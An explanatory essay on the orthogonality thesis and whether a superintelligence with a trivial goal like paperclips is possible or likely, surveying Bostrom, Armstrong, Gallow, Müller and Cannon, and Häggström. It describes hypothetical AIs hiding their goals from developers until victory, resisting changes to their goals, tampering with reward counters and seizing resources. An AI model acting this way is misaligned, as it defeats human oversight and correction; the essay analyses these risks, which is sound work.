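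The number of possible minds is also weak evidence that a mind with a particular property can exist. According to the Alignment Forum page, if a mind takes a million bits to specify, there are 2^1,000,000 chances for some mind to have whatever property you name. The page acknowledges that this argument is extremely general. The argument also fails if the property is impossible, just as none of the infinitely many triangles has four sides.

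A construction is better evidence because it supplies the steps. If someone writes down a complete procedure for choosing actions that works equally well with any goal, anyone who thinks intelligence requires good goals has to show which step fails.

Armstrong's argument comes closest to doing this. He concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false taken literally, and sets aside exceptions much like the ones Bostrom allowed. He first argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any other goal could exist in our universe. He then argues that if people could build human-level AIs at all, they could give them such goals, and that the same is true of superhuman AIs.

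He starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter devised. (The AIXI-tl that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2003 is a cut-down version.) Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible in total, without knowing in advance what sort of environment it is in or what earns reward. AIXI does this as follows:

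1. It treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis, and drops the ones that conflict with what it has observed so far.
2. It gives shorter programs more weight, so that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.
3. For each plan it could follow, it works out the total reward it would get in each remaining environment, multiplies that by the environment's weight, and adds up the results.
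4. It follows the plan with the highest score, and updates its hypotheses after each new observation.

In symbols, AIXI chooses the plan p that maximizes

Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

where q runs over the remaining programs, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(p, q) is the total reward that plan p would earn in environment q. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain in what sense this is optimal. Other agents may do better in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward across all of them with these weights.

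V is the part of the formula that matters for the possibility reading. A reward is just a number, so AIXI would follow the same procedure and be equally intelligent whether the number went up when someone cured a disease or when someone made a paperclip.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer program could carry out the procedure exactly. Hutter's cut-down version is computable, but its computation time grows in proportion to 2^l, where l is the maximum length in bits of the programs it considers. If l is 1,000, 2^l has 302 digits.

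AIXI also isn't quite a paperclip maximizer. It maximizes reward, and according to the Alignment Forum page, AIXI-tl can only have goals that are direct functions of what it senses. If such an agent could tamper with the counter that reports the number of paperclips, it would have no reason to make any. Armstrong sets these measurement problems aside. He also suggests a different ideal agent, a vast computer outside the universe that predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. This ideal agent could aim at actual paperclips, but it is no easier to build.

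Armstrong imagines asking one of these impossible agents to use its enormous resources to design a machine that could run in our world and would pursue the goal as effectively as possible. If the agent succeeded, a machine with that goal could physically exist.

That "if" matters because even an unlimited designer can find only designs that exist, so the thought experiment doesn't prove that an efficient paperclip maximizer is possible. It is more useful for showing how much you have to believe if you deny this. Armstrong points out that a highly motivated human society, with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem, would have to fail to build one. You would also have to believe that no training process or evolutionary pressure could produce one. And because a society can count as an agent, a rich society that badly wanted paperclips would have to be incapable of making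 them efficiently. This last claim is the hardest to believe, as the aliens' offer shows.

Armstrong's arguments about AIs that people could build are looser. He assumes that people could give a human-level AI any goal that some human has had, then suggests ways to extend that range. One, which he calls speculative, is to start with a mind like that of a charity worker obsessed with saving distant strangers, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". Another is to combine an AI whose main goal is to survive with a monitor that erases the AI if paperclip production falls short. The monitor doesn't need to be intelligent because it only has to count paperclips.

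For superhuman AI, Armstrong's best argument involves an oracle, a superintelligent AI that does nothing except answer questions accurately. If the oracle is connected to a human-level AI that wants paperclips, the human-level AI can ask what would happen if it took each of its options, then pick the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the two amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. So if you think superintelligence always brings good goals, you also have to think that nobody could build an oracle and use it this way. Armstrong accepts that all this falls short of proof for AIs that people could build. He claims only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes that wording for blurring what is possible with what is likely.

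Dung adds evidence from existing machines. Developers can train an AI to excel at almost any reward function if the rewards aren't too rare. Some game-playing systems have found exploits that let them score indefinitely by moving in circles, a pointless behaviour that still takes skill. One weakness of the comparison is that a system can learn to pursue something other than what its reward measures, as happened in the coin experiment. These systems also have narrow abilities, and Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the broad competence of a superintelligence.

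That leaves ideal agents that are fully general but impossible to build, and real ones that can do only a few things. A critic could still hope that any agent between these extremes would have good goals. But there would have to be some reason why efficient decision-making is possible when the goal is to protect sapient life but not when it is to make paperclips. Nobody has found such a reason, and it's hard to see what it could be.

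### The weak form and the strong form

The Alignment Forum page distinguishes two forms of the orthogonality thesis. According to the weak form, an agent that pursues paperclips is possible, because making paperclips is a goal that an agent can reason about. According to the strong form, this agent also doesn't need to be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and it faces no difficulties beyond those of making paperclips.

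Suppose a paperclip maximizer could stay devoted to its goal only if its designers gave it a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless paperclips are and also made it worse at science. The strong form would then be false, though the weak form would still be true.

The paperclip example on its own supports only the weak form. The aliens' offer is meant to support the strong form by persuading the reader that wanting paperclips for their own sake would not make an AI less capable than an equally advanced AI working for payment.

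Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), thinks the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false. Taylor takes it to mean that an agent's code would be as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, give or take a constant. But some goals may suit some minds better than others. Paperclips are an obvious category to a creature with roughly human intelligence. A mind that understood the world through much more advanced physics would have to translate the idea of a paperclip into its new terms, and Taylor doubts there is a satisfactory way to do this.

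Taylor also uses the aliens' offer to argue against the strong form. The offer changes what people believe about paperclips, and they then act as if their desires had changed. This works because a change in beliefs can have the same effect on choices as a change in desires. Someone who thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely tomorrow could double the odds they give to rain, halve the value they put on everything that might happen in the rain, and still make exactly the same choices, because the two changes cancel out. If nobody can separate a person's beliefs from their desires by observing their behaviour, it's doubtful that greater intelligence would improve the beliefs and leave the desires unchanged.

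These are good reasons not to take the strong form for granted, but they count much less against the weak form. Taylor thinks one of the essay's arguments casts doubt on the weak form too, but says in the comments that something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a LessWrong essay, goes further than Taylor but concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. It disputes only whether such a goal would survive reflection and competition.

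The strong form is more relevant to what AI developers might produce by accident. If an AI needed an elaborate blind spot to pursue a worthless goal, developers would be unlikely to create such an AI unintentionally. The strong form, if true, removes that obstacle, but there could be plenty of others.

### How often such minds would arise

The paperclip maximizer shows that an intelligent AI could have worthless goals, but not what proportion of real AIs will have them, just as the number 2 proves that not all primes are odd without showing what proportion are. Armstrong says that the first advanced AIs will come from a specific team using specific methods, probably aimed at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the orthogonality thesis is relevant to that team mainly as a warning that intelligence won't supply good goals by itself.

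*Orthogonality* also says that the thesis doesn't settle how hard it is to give an AI one goal or another. It adds in parentheses, as a separate point, that current training methods make only complex, weird and unintended preferences especially easy to instil. By contrast, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks, as Dung describes his view, that learning to respond to moral considerations may be bound up with learning about everything else, so AIs that became superintelligent would by default become morally capable too. Railton doesn't claim that this is the only way to build a superintelligence. He could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that a paperclip maximizer is possible and still disagree almost completely about what AI companies will build.

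## The premise needed to get from possible to likely

Suppose that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist. It doesn't follow that anyone is likely to build one, or anything like one.

A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* uses cars, an example borrowed from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, to argue that a goal can be possible without being likely. In principle, engineers could give a car any goal, perhaps even running people over. But to estimate how many pedestrians cars will hit next year, you would study brakes, drivers and road junctions, and knowing that such a car is possible would be almost no help. A commenter on a LessWrong post, *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, goes further, saying the orthogonality thesis is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1.

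### Five candidates for the premise

A forecast needs a bridging premise, and writers on AI risk have offered at least five:

- An AI's goal is in effect a random draw from all possible goals. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argued roughly this in an online comment. Unless we have a specific reason to think we will be sampling from a tiny part of an enormous space, he asked, "why should we believe we will hit the target?"
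- Simple goals are easier to install than humane ones, so a developer who is careless or in a hurry will end up with a simple one. Bostrom said that they are easier in his 2012 paper, and added the hurried developer in his 2014 book.
- Training misses its target. Yudkowsky and Soares say this in the online supplement to their 2025 book, where they argue that current methods tend to produce weird preferences nobody intended.
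- An AI that acquires a worthless goal keeps it as it becomes more intelligent. The reference page on orthogonality, in the version on the website Arbital, argues for this, and *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues against it.
- The AI passes its developers' tests and gains enough power to act on its goal. Bostrom's treacherous turn covers the tests. Yudkowsky covered both parts in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, where he said that a paperclip maximizer would hide its real goal until it was nearly certain of victory, and that AIs might become more capable very quickly.

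The random draw, the easy goal and the training error are competing explanations of where a bad goal would come from, so a forecaster needs only one of them. For the forecast to hold, the goal must then both persist and escape detection.

Taken literally, the random draw is the hardest of these to believe. Gallow grants it for the sake of argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) but thinks it is fair to doubt. If developers train an AI for a particular task, it seems more likely to want to do that task than any one of the countless others. A commenter on the post *orthogonality is expensive* adds that even if every goal is possible, it doesn't follow that all goals are equally likely, or even that an advanced AI will have goals.

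The random draw also conflicts with Bostrom's premise about simple goals, so refuting the draw does not refute Bostrom. If you picked at random from all the goals that take up to a million bits to write down, nearly every pick would be close to a million bits long, and something as short as "make paperclips" would almost never come up. Bostrom instead expects short goals to come up unusually often. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that he is asserting a fairly strong pattern in what AIs will want, though not a comforting one.

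The argument from training errors depends on how narrow the range of acceptable goals is. In another copy of the discussion of *orthogonality is expensive*, a commenter pictures human values as either a thin thread in the space of possible goals or a large, fuzzy region. If they are a thread, almost any error in training will push the AI off it. If they are a large region, training errors could push an AI some distance and still leave it with goals that people can live with. The same discussion includes a way the argument could fail even if the range is narrow. If AI develops slowly and developers delete any system that misbehaves, the surviving systems might become friendlier over time, provided that the bad ones can't hide what they are.

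Armstrong makes a related point against people who expect every superintelligence to end up with the same morality. If developers can't reliably install the goal they want, he asks, why would their failures narrow the range of goals instead of widening it? Accidents and faulty code would presumably make the goals more varied. That's a good reason to expect variety, but how many of those goals would be disastrous depends on how large the errors are and how much error people could tolerate.

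### Two forecasters who accept orthogonality

An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on the premises. Ana and Ben both accept the orthogonality thesis. Each estimates the chance that a particular superintelligence will pursue a worthless goal without anyone noticing in time, and they break the problem into four steps. The probability given for each step assumes that the previous steps have happened.

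| Step | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A worthless goal arises | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The goal persists as the AI gets smarter | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The AI pursues it without limit | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Nobody detects the problem in time | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| All four (multiplied) | about 0.52 | 0.0015 |

Ana thinks the outcome slightly more likely than not, while Ben puts it at about one in 670, so her estimate is roughly 350 times his. No argument about which minds are possible would bring them closer together. Such an argument could only change the estimate of someone who assigned zero probability because they thought intelligence rules out bad goals, and both Ana and Ben assign more than zero.

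Ana and Ben disagree most in the table about whether the bad goal arises, where her figure is nine times his, and whether it goes undetected, where hers is eight times his. Her figure for whether it persists is less than twice his. So they would do better to study training and testing than to argue about David Hume.

Ben could find support for his numbers in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, which lists nine ways intelligence and good motives might go together. For example, giving an AI goals that suit humans might be about as easy as giving it any others, and nearly all developers would want to do so. The practical route to superintelligence might be to copy human brains, which come with human motives. Or companies might build AIs as services with limited jobs instead of as agents that maximize something. The post takes no position on how likely these possibilities are, and argues only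 that they are open questions and that people should be slower to dismiss them.

A commenter on the post also questions the step about limitless pursuit. AlphaZero, a board-game program, uses all the computing power it is given but doesn't seek more. The commenter adds that for every very intelligent person like Jeff Bezos, who gathers enormous resources, there is someone like the physicist Edward Witten, who mostly does physics. Someone replied that AlphaZero isn't smart enough to be a useful test, and that evolution made humans imperfectly rational and broadly friendly to each other. Both objections are fair. The examples show that skill can exist without a drive to acquire resources, but they come from a narrow program and from evolved animals.

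Multiplying the probabilities of steps can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If an AI keeps its bad goal by hiding it from the people who would change it, the goals that persist will tend to be the hidden ones, and Ben's 0.1 for going undetected is too low. Someone can also make almost any outcome look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each give about 0.11.

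### A million unlikely goals

Critics often say that nobody will ever build an AI that wants paperclips. Suppose they are right, or very nearly. In a second invented example, there are a million trivial goals that an AI might end up with, such as making paperclips, calculating digits of pi or counting grains of sand. Each has a probability of one in two million, and an AI can have only one of them as its final goal. The chance of paperclips is then 0.00005%, but the chance of some trivial goal is

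1,000,000 × 1/2,000,000 = 1/2

A lottery works the same way. Each ticket is very unlikely to win, but that's no reason to think that nobody will.

The implausibility of paperclips therefore counts against the literal forecast but barely weakens the broader forecast that an AI will pursue some goal of this kind. A critic of the broader forecast needs an objection that applies to the other goals too. For example, the objection that developers would notice an AI with a pointless goal and retrain it applies to all of them, if true, while the objection that no company would order unlimited paperclips applies only to paperclips.

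The example doesn't support the class forecast either, because the total of one-half depends on the probability assigned to each goal. If each goal had a chance of one in two billion, the total would be one in two thousand, with the same number of trivial goals. A long list of bad goals is alarming only if you have some reason to think they aren't all extremely improbable.

### The charge of equivocation

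People have complained for years that advocates treat what is possible as likely. In January 2016, in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Anton Geraschenko worried that the orthogonality thesis was "true-but-useless" when people defended it and "useful-but-implausible" when they drew conclusions from it, and that they might not notice the switch. Yudkowsky replied that the huge number of possible minds "doesn't finish the story", but that it does counter sloppy intuitions, such as a hunch that AIs will mostly want to be left alone. Geraschenko accepted that purpose but still saw no argument that the thesis held for the agents we ought to care about.

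*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* developed this criticism in 2022. It separates the claim that unfriendly AI is possible from two stronger claims: that it is fairly likely, and that it is nearly certain because intelligence and goals are almost independent.

The post's author partly blames the word "orthogonality". On two threads of a statistics question-and-answer site, the most popular answers take "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated", which suggests independence. The author also describes people answering doubts about AI risk by paraphrasing Bostrom's line that intelligence and motivation are like orthogonal axes on a graph. That line states a conclusion, so it can't serve as the argument for it.

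Independence between goals and intelligence wouldn't be enough to predict disaster. If 95% of simple AIs had goals that people could live with, independence would mean that 95% of superintelligent AIs did too. Predicting disaster also requires assuming that goals are drawn at random, and the post presents the two assumptions together.

The post gives three examples of the stronger interpretation, which vary in quality. The clearest comes from a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues that compares the cost-effectiveness of work on AI with preparing food supplies for global catastrophes. Citing Bostrom, they write that "the goals of the intelligence are essentially arbitrary". In his comment about hitting the target, Miles also starts by assuming a random draw, although he allows for a specific reason to think otherwise. Developers' efforts might well be such a reason.

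The philosopher William MacAskill is a less convincing example. In *What We Owe the Future*, he describes the scenario most associated with Bostrom's 2014 book, in which a single AI improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. "Almost certainly," he writes, "its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims." This claim about likelihood is stronger than Bostrom's hedged version. But an AI's aims could differ from humanity's without being worthless, and MacAskill doesn't give orthogonality as the reason in that sentence.

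The post's author acknowledges that its two polls had flaws beyond their small samples. In the first, 14 of 16 people chose little or no relationship, but they might have meant only the modest claim that intelligence doesn't strictly entail any particular goal. In the second, 10 of 13 chose theoretical possibility, but an early comment had called one of the other answers clearly false, which presumably discouraged people from choosing it. The author guesses that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to mean independence, a range too wide to show whether most do.

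### The replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that the modest claim is the real orthogonality thesis. Showing that AI will be hard to align takes further arguments, and Byrnes thought well-known writers supply them. Bostrom and Stuart Russell, for example, discuss instrumental convergence or Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone optimizes for it. Ajeya Cotra discusses inner misalignment. Byrnes hadn't come across people who treated orthogonality as the whole case for worrying.

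One reader in the same discussion wrote that until reading the post they had thought the thesis was the main reason for researchers' concern. Another had never considered the difference between "no known law connects intelligence and goals" and "intelligence and goals are uncorrelated". These two comments show that the confusion exists, but not how common it is. The post's author was particularly worried about non-experts who decide where to donate or which career to pursue.

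Byrnes also separated two questions that the polls had combined. He accepts something like the independence claim for the space of all possible intelligent algorithms. But he thinks it much less likely that human programmers will create an AI with a randomly selected goal, because they won't choose algorithms at random. He is still pessimistic about AI, so his view is a counterexample to critics who think the class forecast depends on goals being selected at random.

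Another reply is that the thesis was only meant to rebut the idea that a clever enough AI is bound to be kind. The post's author agrees that the arguments may be useful for this.

Removing a reason for complacency can legitimately change a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that you are 90% sure that superintelligence guarantees good goals, and you think that without a guarantee there would be a 20% chance of worthless goals. Your overall estimate is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the paperclip maximizer convinces you that there is no guarantee, your estimate rises to 20%. That's a tenfold increase, but you already believed the 20% figure for some reason other than the thesis.

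Yudkowsky's debate with Caplan shows how easily the two uses get mixed up. Yudkowsky argued from orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid capability gains that AI is "not automatically nice" and "by default does things we regard as harmful". A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objected that this was compatible with AI being easy to align. Another pointed out that the quotation stopped just before Yudkowsky said there were further reasons why the problem might be hard, a part the first commenter hadn't seen.

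Even with the missing sentence restored, "by default" is ambiguous. It could mean what happens if nobody tries to prevent it, or what will probably happen given the efforts people are likely to make. In the discussion, someone called the phrase murky because the default could also be that developers never build an AI that maximizes anything without limit. A defender replied that "by default" meant business as usual. The defender agreed that this could include AIs with limited jobs, but said that sufficiently powerful AIs would very likely develop dangerous goals anyway. We can't determine from orthogonality which default is right.

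Other defenders argue that a modest probability is enough. One commenter wrote that things might go well a thousand times and then go wrong "when the 1042nd AGI is started". If each AI had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster among 1,042 AIs would be 1 − 0.999^1042, or about 65%. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since companies copy each other's methods. The first thousand AIs might also help contain the next one. The post's author similarly argues that a paperclip maximizer will have little hope of conquering the universe if friendly AIs have a decent head start.

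An unlikely catastrophe can still be worth worrying about if it would kill enough people. Ben's estimate of 0.0015, multiplied by about eight billion people, comes to 12 million expected deaths, so someone who agreed with Ben could reasonably want governments to spend a lot on prevention. This argument still depends on the probability, because at one in a trillion the expected number of deaths would be less than one. The post's author accepts that any uncertainty is a reason for some concern, but adds that the more confident we are in alignment, the more we should prioritize other problems.

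### What an AI with random desires would do

Gallow accepts the random draw, which most critics attack directly, and asks whether catastrophe would follow from it. He challenges the claim that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence. He attributes this claim to Bostrom, but notes that Bostrom saw only "the outlines of an argument for fearing" that it is true.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia that faces a choice between several actions. Each way the world could turn out, W, gets a number D(W) for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. The value of an action A is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if Sia takes that action:

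Σ_W D(W) · P_A(W)

Sia picks the action with the highest value. Gallow represents random desires by drawing each D(W) independently, with the same average for every outcome and high and low values equally likely.

If Sia's desires are random and only two actions are available, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. For any set of desires that favours the first action, an equally probable mirror-image set favours the second. So if the only options were to seize a power station or leave it alone, random desires alone wouldn't make Sia more likely to seize it.

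With more options or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases:

- Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible outcomes has a value close to the average, because good and bad outcomes cancel out, while an action with one certain outcome can be extremely good or extremely bad. The best of several options is usually an extreme one. (This result assumes that the desires follow a bell curve.)
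- Sia leans towards keeping its present desires in many simple cases, since a future Sia with different desires might choose something that the present one dislikes.
- Sia leans towards choices that lead to more choices. If it can take one prize now or wait and choose from four others, the first prize has only a one-in-five chance of being its favourite.

The biases can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three actions, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He finds no general bias towards survival, better technology or gathering resources, and he shows that wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so the bias favours it.

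Gallow also distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". If you ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either.

These results count against forecasting catastrophe from random desires alone. They count much less against the conditional reading of the paperclip story, because a paperclip maximizer's desires aren't random in Gallow's sense. In his model, an agent can assign completely unrelated values to two worlds that differ by a single atom. A paperclip maximizer assigns similar values to worlds with similar numbers of paperclips, however those worlds came about, so extra steel and electricity are useful to it in a great many situations.

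A random draw of goals can also represent a forecaster's ignorance instead of the way an AI gets its goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses randomly generated goals this way, assuming no knowledge of an agent's ultimate goals. That's a reasonable way to study instrumental convergence in general, but people who forecast real AI know some relevant facts, including what developers are aiming for and how they train their systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's argument in this direction. Predicting what a given AI will do from what most possible goals would favour requires assumptions about how that AI learns and the environment in which it trains.

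## Whether a trivial goal would survive reflection and competition

Suppose training goes wrong and an AI about as clever as a person comes to want paperclips. The paperclip story requires the AI to keep wanting them as it becomes vastly more capable, learns where the goal came from, and perhaps meets rivals with other goals. Ana and Ben, the two invented forecasters, gave this step probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5.

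### Why an agent would protect its goal

Bostrom's 2012 paper gives the usual argument that an agent would keep its goal, under the name goal-content integrity. An agent that still wants paperclips next year will probably make more of them than one that has lost interest, so an agent that wants paperclips now has a reason to prevent any change to that desire. The argument applies only to final goals. The same agent would readily drop a plan to mine iron if it found a better source of steel.

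Bostrom thinks an AI's motive to keep its present goals is in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation. Software can copy itself, move to new hardware and swap memories. An AI that wants paperclips therefore loses little if someone deletes it after it has made a copy that also wants paperclips, but it loses a great deal if it survives with a different goal. The bias Gallow found towards keeping one's present desires supports Bostrom's view.

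Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- Other agents can see what it wants. They may refuse to make deals with an AI they can't trust, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them check that it has.
- Other agents care what it wants, and it changes its goals to please them or to frustrate them.
- It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion.
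- Part of its goal costs more to store or process than it is worth, because the situations it covers will almost never arise.

A footnote adds that an agent whose picture of the world changes may have to restate its old goal in new terms.

Few of these exceptions would apply to a paperclip maximizer. It has no goals about its own goals, and "as many paperclips as possible" takes up very little memory. It might change its goal as part of a bargain, but only if the bargain led to more paperclips.

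People let their values drift much more freely. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child without much liking children, expecting to love the child once it arrives. He suggests this person may already want to become someone who cares about a child, or may want the experience of being a parent. If so, gaining the new value would satisfy one the person already had. He also thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what their values are.

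Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. A LessWrong discussion of their paper includes a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will stop wanting a blue wall unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting anything she wants. She never seems to act irrationally. A critic replied that she does so when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants a blue wall and knowingly prevents it.

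The disagreement is partly about how an agent evaluates the future. Write V₀(s_t) for how good the world is at time t according to the goal the agent has now, and V_t(s_t) for how good it is according to whatever goal the agent has at time t. An agent that maximizes

Σ_t V₀(s_t)

will protect its present goal. An agent that maximizes

Σ_t V_t(s_t)

won't. As another participant pointed out, it would want to rewrite itself immediately so that its goal was very easy to achieve. One of the paper's authors replied that they don't assume this second kind of agent, and that they aren't predicting that AIs will change their goals. They claim only that an AI that did so would not be making a mistake about means and ends.

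A paperclip maximizer, as people normally imagine it, judges the future by its present goal, because it wants as many paperclips as possible ever to exist. The timing problem therefore does little to weaken the conditional reading. It weakens a forecast more, because a forecast needs some reason to think that real AIs will judge the future by their present goals. The participant's reason was that humans roughly do this, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. The author thought this argument was strong but applied only if superintelligence isn't completely alien, whereas Bostrom's argument was supposed to cover alien minds too.

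An AI that isn't yet very capable might also want to keep its goal but not know how to protect it. Its developers could retrain it, or it could accidentally change the goal while upgrading itself.

### Whether a general intelligence would think again

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard case for AI risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but argue that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense.

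Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, has a lot of this skill but is no threat to anyone. To become a threat, a program like it would have to think about the world beyond the board and realize that someone could switch it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this wider ability general intelligence. They ask why an AI that can step back from the game to think about its electricity supply couldn't step back further and ask whether winning at Go is worth the trouble.

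Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a vastly improved AlphaGo might have. People who worry about AI expect it to realize that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They would expect a mind that far surpasses humans to be able to reflect on its goal and give it up, since a human brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could do so.

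Müller and Cannon point out that AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, and similar designs have no way to revise their reward functions. AIXI's constancy therefore isn't evidence about whether an AI that could revise its goal would keep it. The human examples show that some people sometimes revise a silly goal and choose a better one, but they don't show that every general intelligence would do either.

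Müller and Cannon considered four ways in which an AI might fail to adopt better goals: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. Häggström (2021) replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He rejects the first possibility because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that humans can, and the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often an AI would reflect on its final goal, which he thinks may depend on its design. His main claim is that reflection would rarely change the goal.

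Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips that would result, and by that standard switching is almost always a bad idea.

Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the paperclip maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The paperclip maximizer calculates that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it gives up its goal. This looks like the bargains on Bostrom's list, and it doesn't involve discovering that paperclips are pointless.

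Häggström addresses the thoughts that the Go program supposedly can't have by distinguishing between being able to consider a claim and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. It could also consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the claim is false whenever the killing leaves the number of wins unchanged, and a clever Go program wouldn't accept it. Häggström suggests that humans are more flexible about their goals because they are confused about what they want, and that this flexibility isn't a sign of greater intelligence.

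This reply defeats the charge that the risk argument must rely on two kinds of intelligence. An AI could think about anything and still judge every option by how many paperclips it would produce. But the reply doesn't show that a real AI would be like that, as an exchange Häggström recounts shows. Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked him why the AI couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that if it could, its goal would never have been to maximize paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable goals of the paperclip kind are possible.

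The circularity is a bigger problem for a forecast than for an illustration. An AI that held the goal provisionally might behave exactly like a true paperclip maximizer until it found a goal it considered worthier. Defining a paperclip maximizer as an AI that would never give up the goal doesn't help predict which of the two a training process will produce.

### If some goals really are better than others

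Müller and Cannon don't say which goals a reflective AI would choose, but *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) gives a reason to expect good ones. The blogger puts the probability of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, at about 85%. If it is true, some things are worth pursuing, and a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann should be able to work out that pleasure is one of them and paperclips aren't. Similarly, Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays would start to care about it if he were fully rational, because the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is.

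An AI that took over the world would presumably know calculus and know that there can't be a married bachelor, neither of which it would have learned by observation. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be bizarre for an AI to grasp truths like these and miss the moral ones. The blogger gives little weight to the fact that people can picture a brilliant paperclip maximizer, since they can also picture a superb reasoner who denies evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to deny it.

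The post quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on an oddity in the paperclip story. The AI is supposed to understand human moral philosophy better than any human, so that it can deceive people, yet it never uses this knowledge to question its own instructions. Aaronson acknowledges that this is possible but denies "that it's trivial."

Bostrom argues that even if Hume was wrong, an agent might plan superbly without ever grasping the moral truths. Bentham's Bulldog sees no more reason to expect such a capable agent to miss moral truths than to miss truths about black holes. But an AI that was wrong about black holes would make failed predictions and could learn from them. It's hard to say which of its predictions would fail if it were wrong about whether paperclips matter.

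A commenter on the post made a related point by comparing the space of possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a coherent set of views. Reasoning pulls you towards a nearby centre, but nothing marks the true one, so your conclusions may depend on where you started, however well you reason.

Häggström objects that an AI could learn the moral facts without changing its goal. If "wrong" means "against the Ten Commandments", a Go-playing program can work out that killing everyone would be wrong and still do it. Moral knowledge would change the program's goal only if moral realism were true, the moral facts were knowable, and internalism (the view that knowing what is right motivates one to do it) were correct. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but says that if it were true, it would defeat most of his own reasoning about paperclips.

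Requiring all of this makes the conclusion less likely than moral realism alone. Take the blogger's 85% for moral facts, and suppose, to invent the other two numbers, that the remaining conditions have an 80% chance each. Then

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.54

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reaches a similar verdict, giving the orthogonality thesis a nearly 50% chance of being true. If Ana came to think there was an even chance that any superintelligence would correct its own goals, her estimate would halve, from 0.52 to 0.26. Nobody should find 0.26 reassuring, and Bentham's Bulldog still gives AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity.

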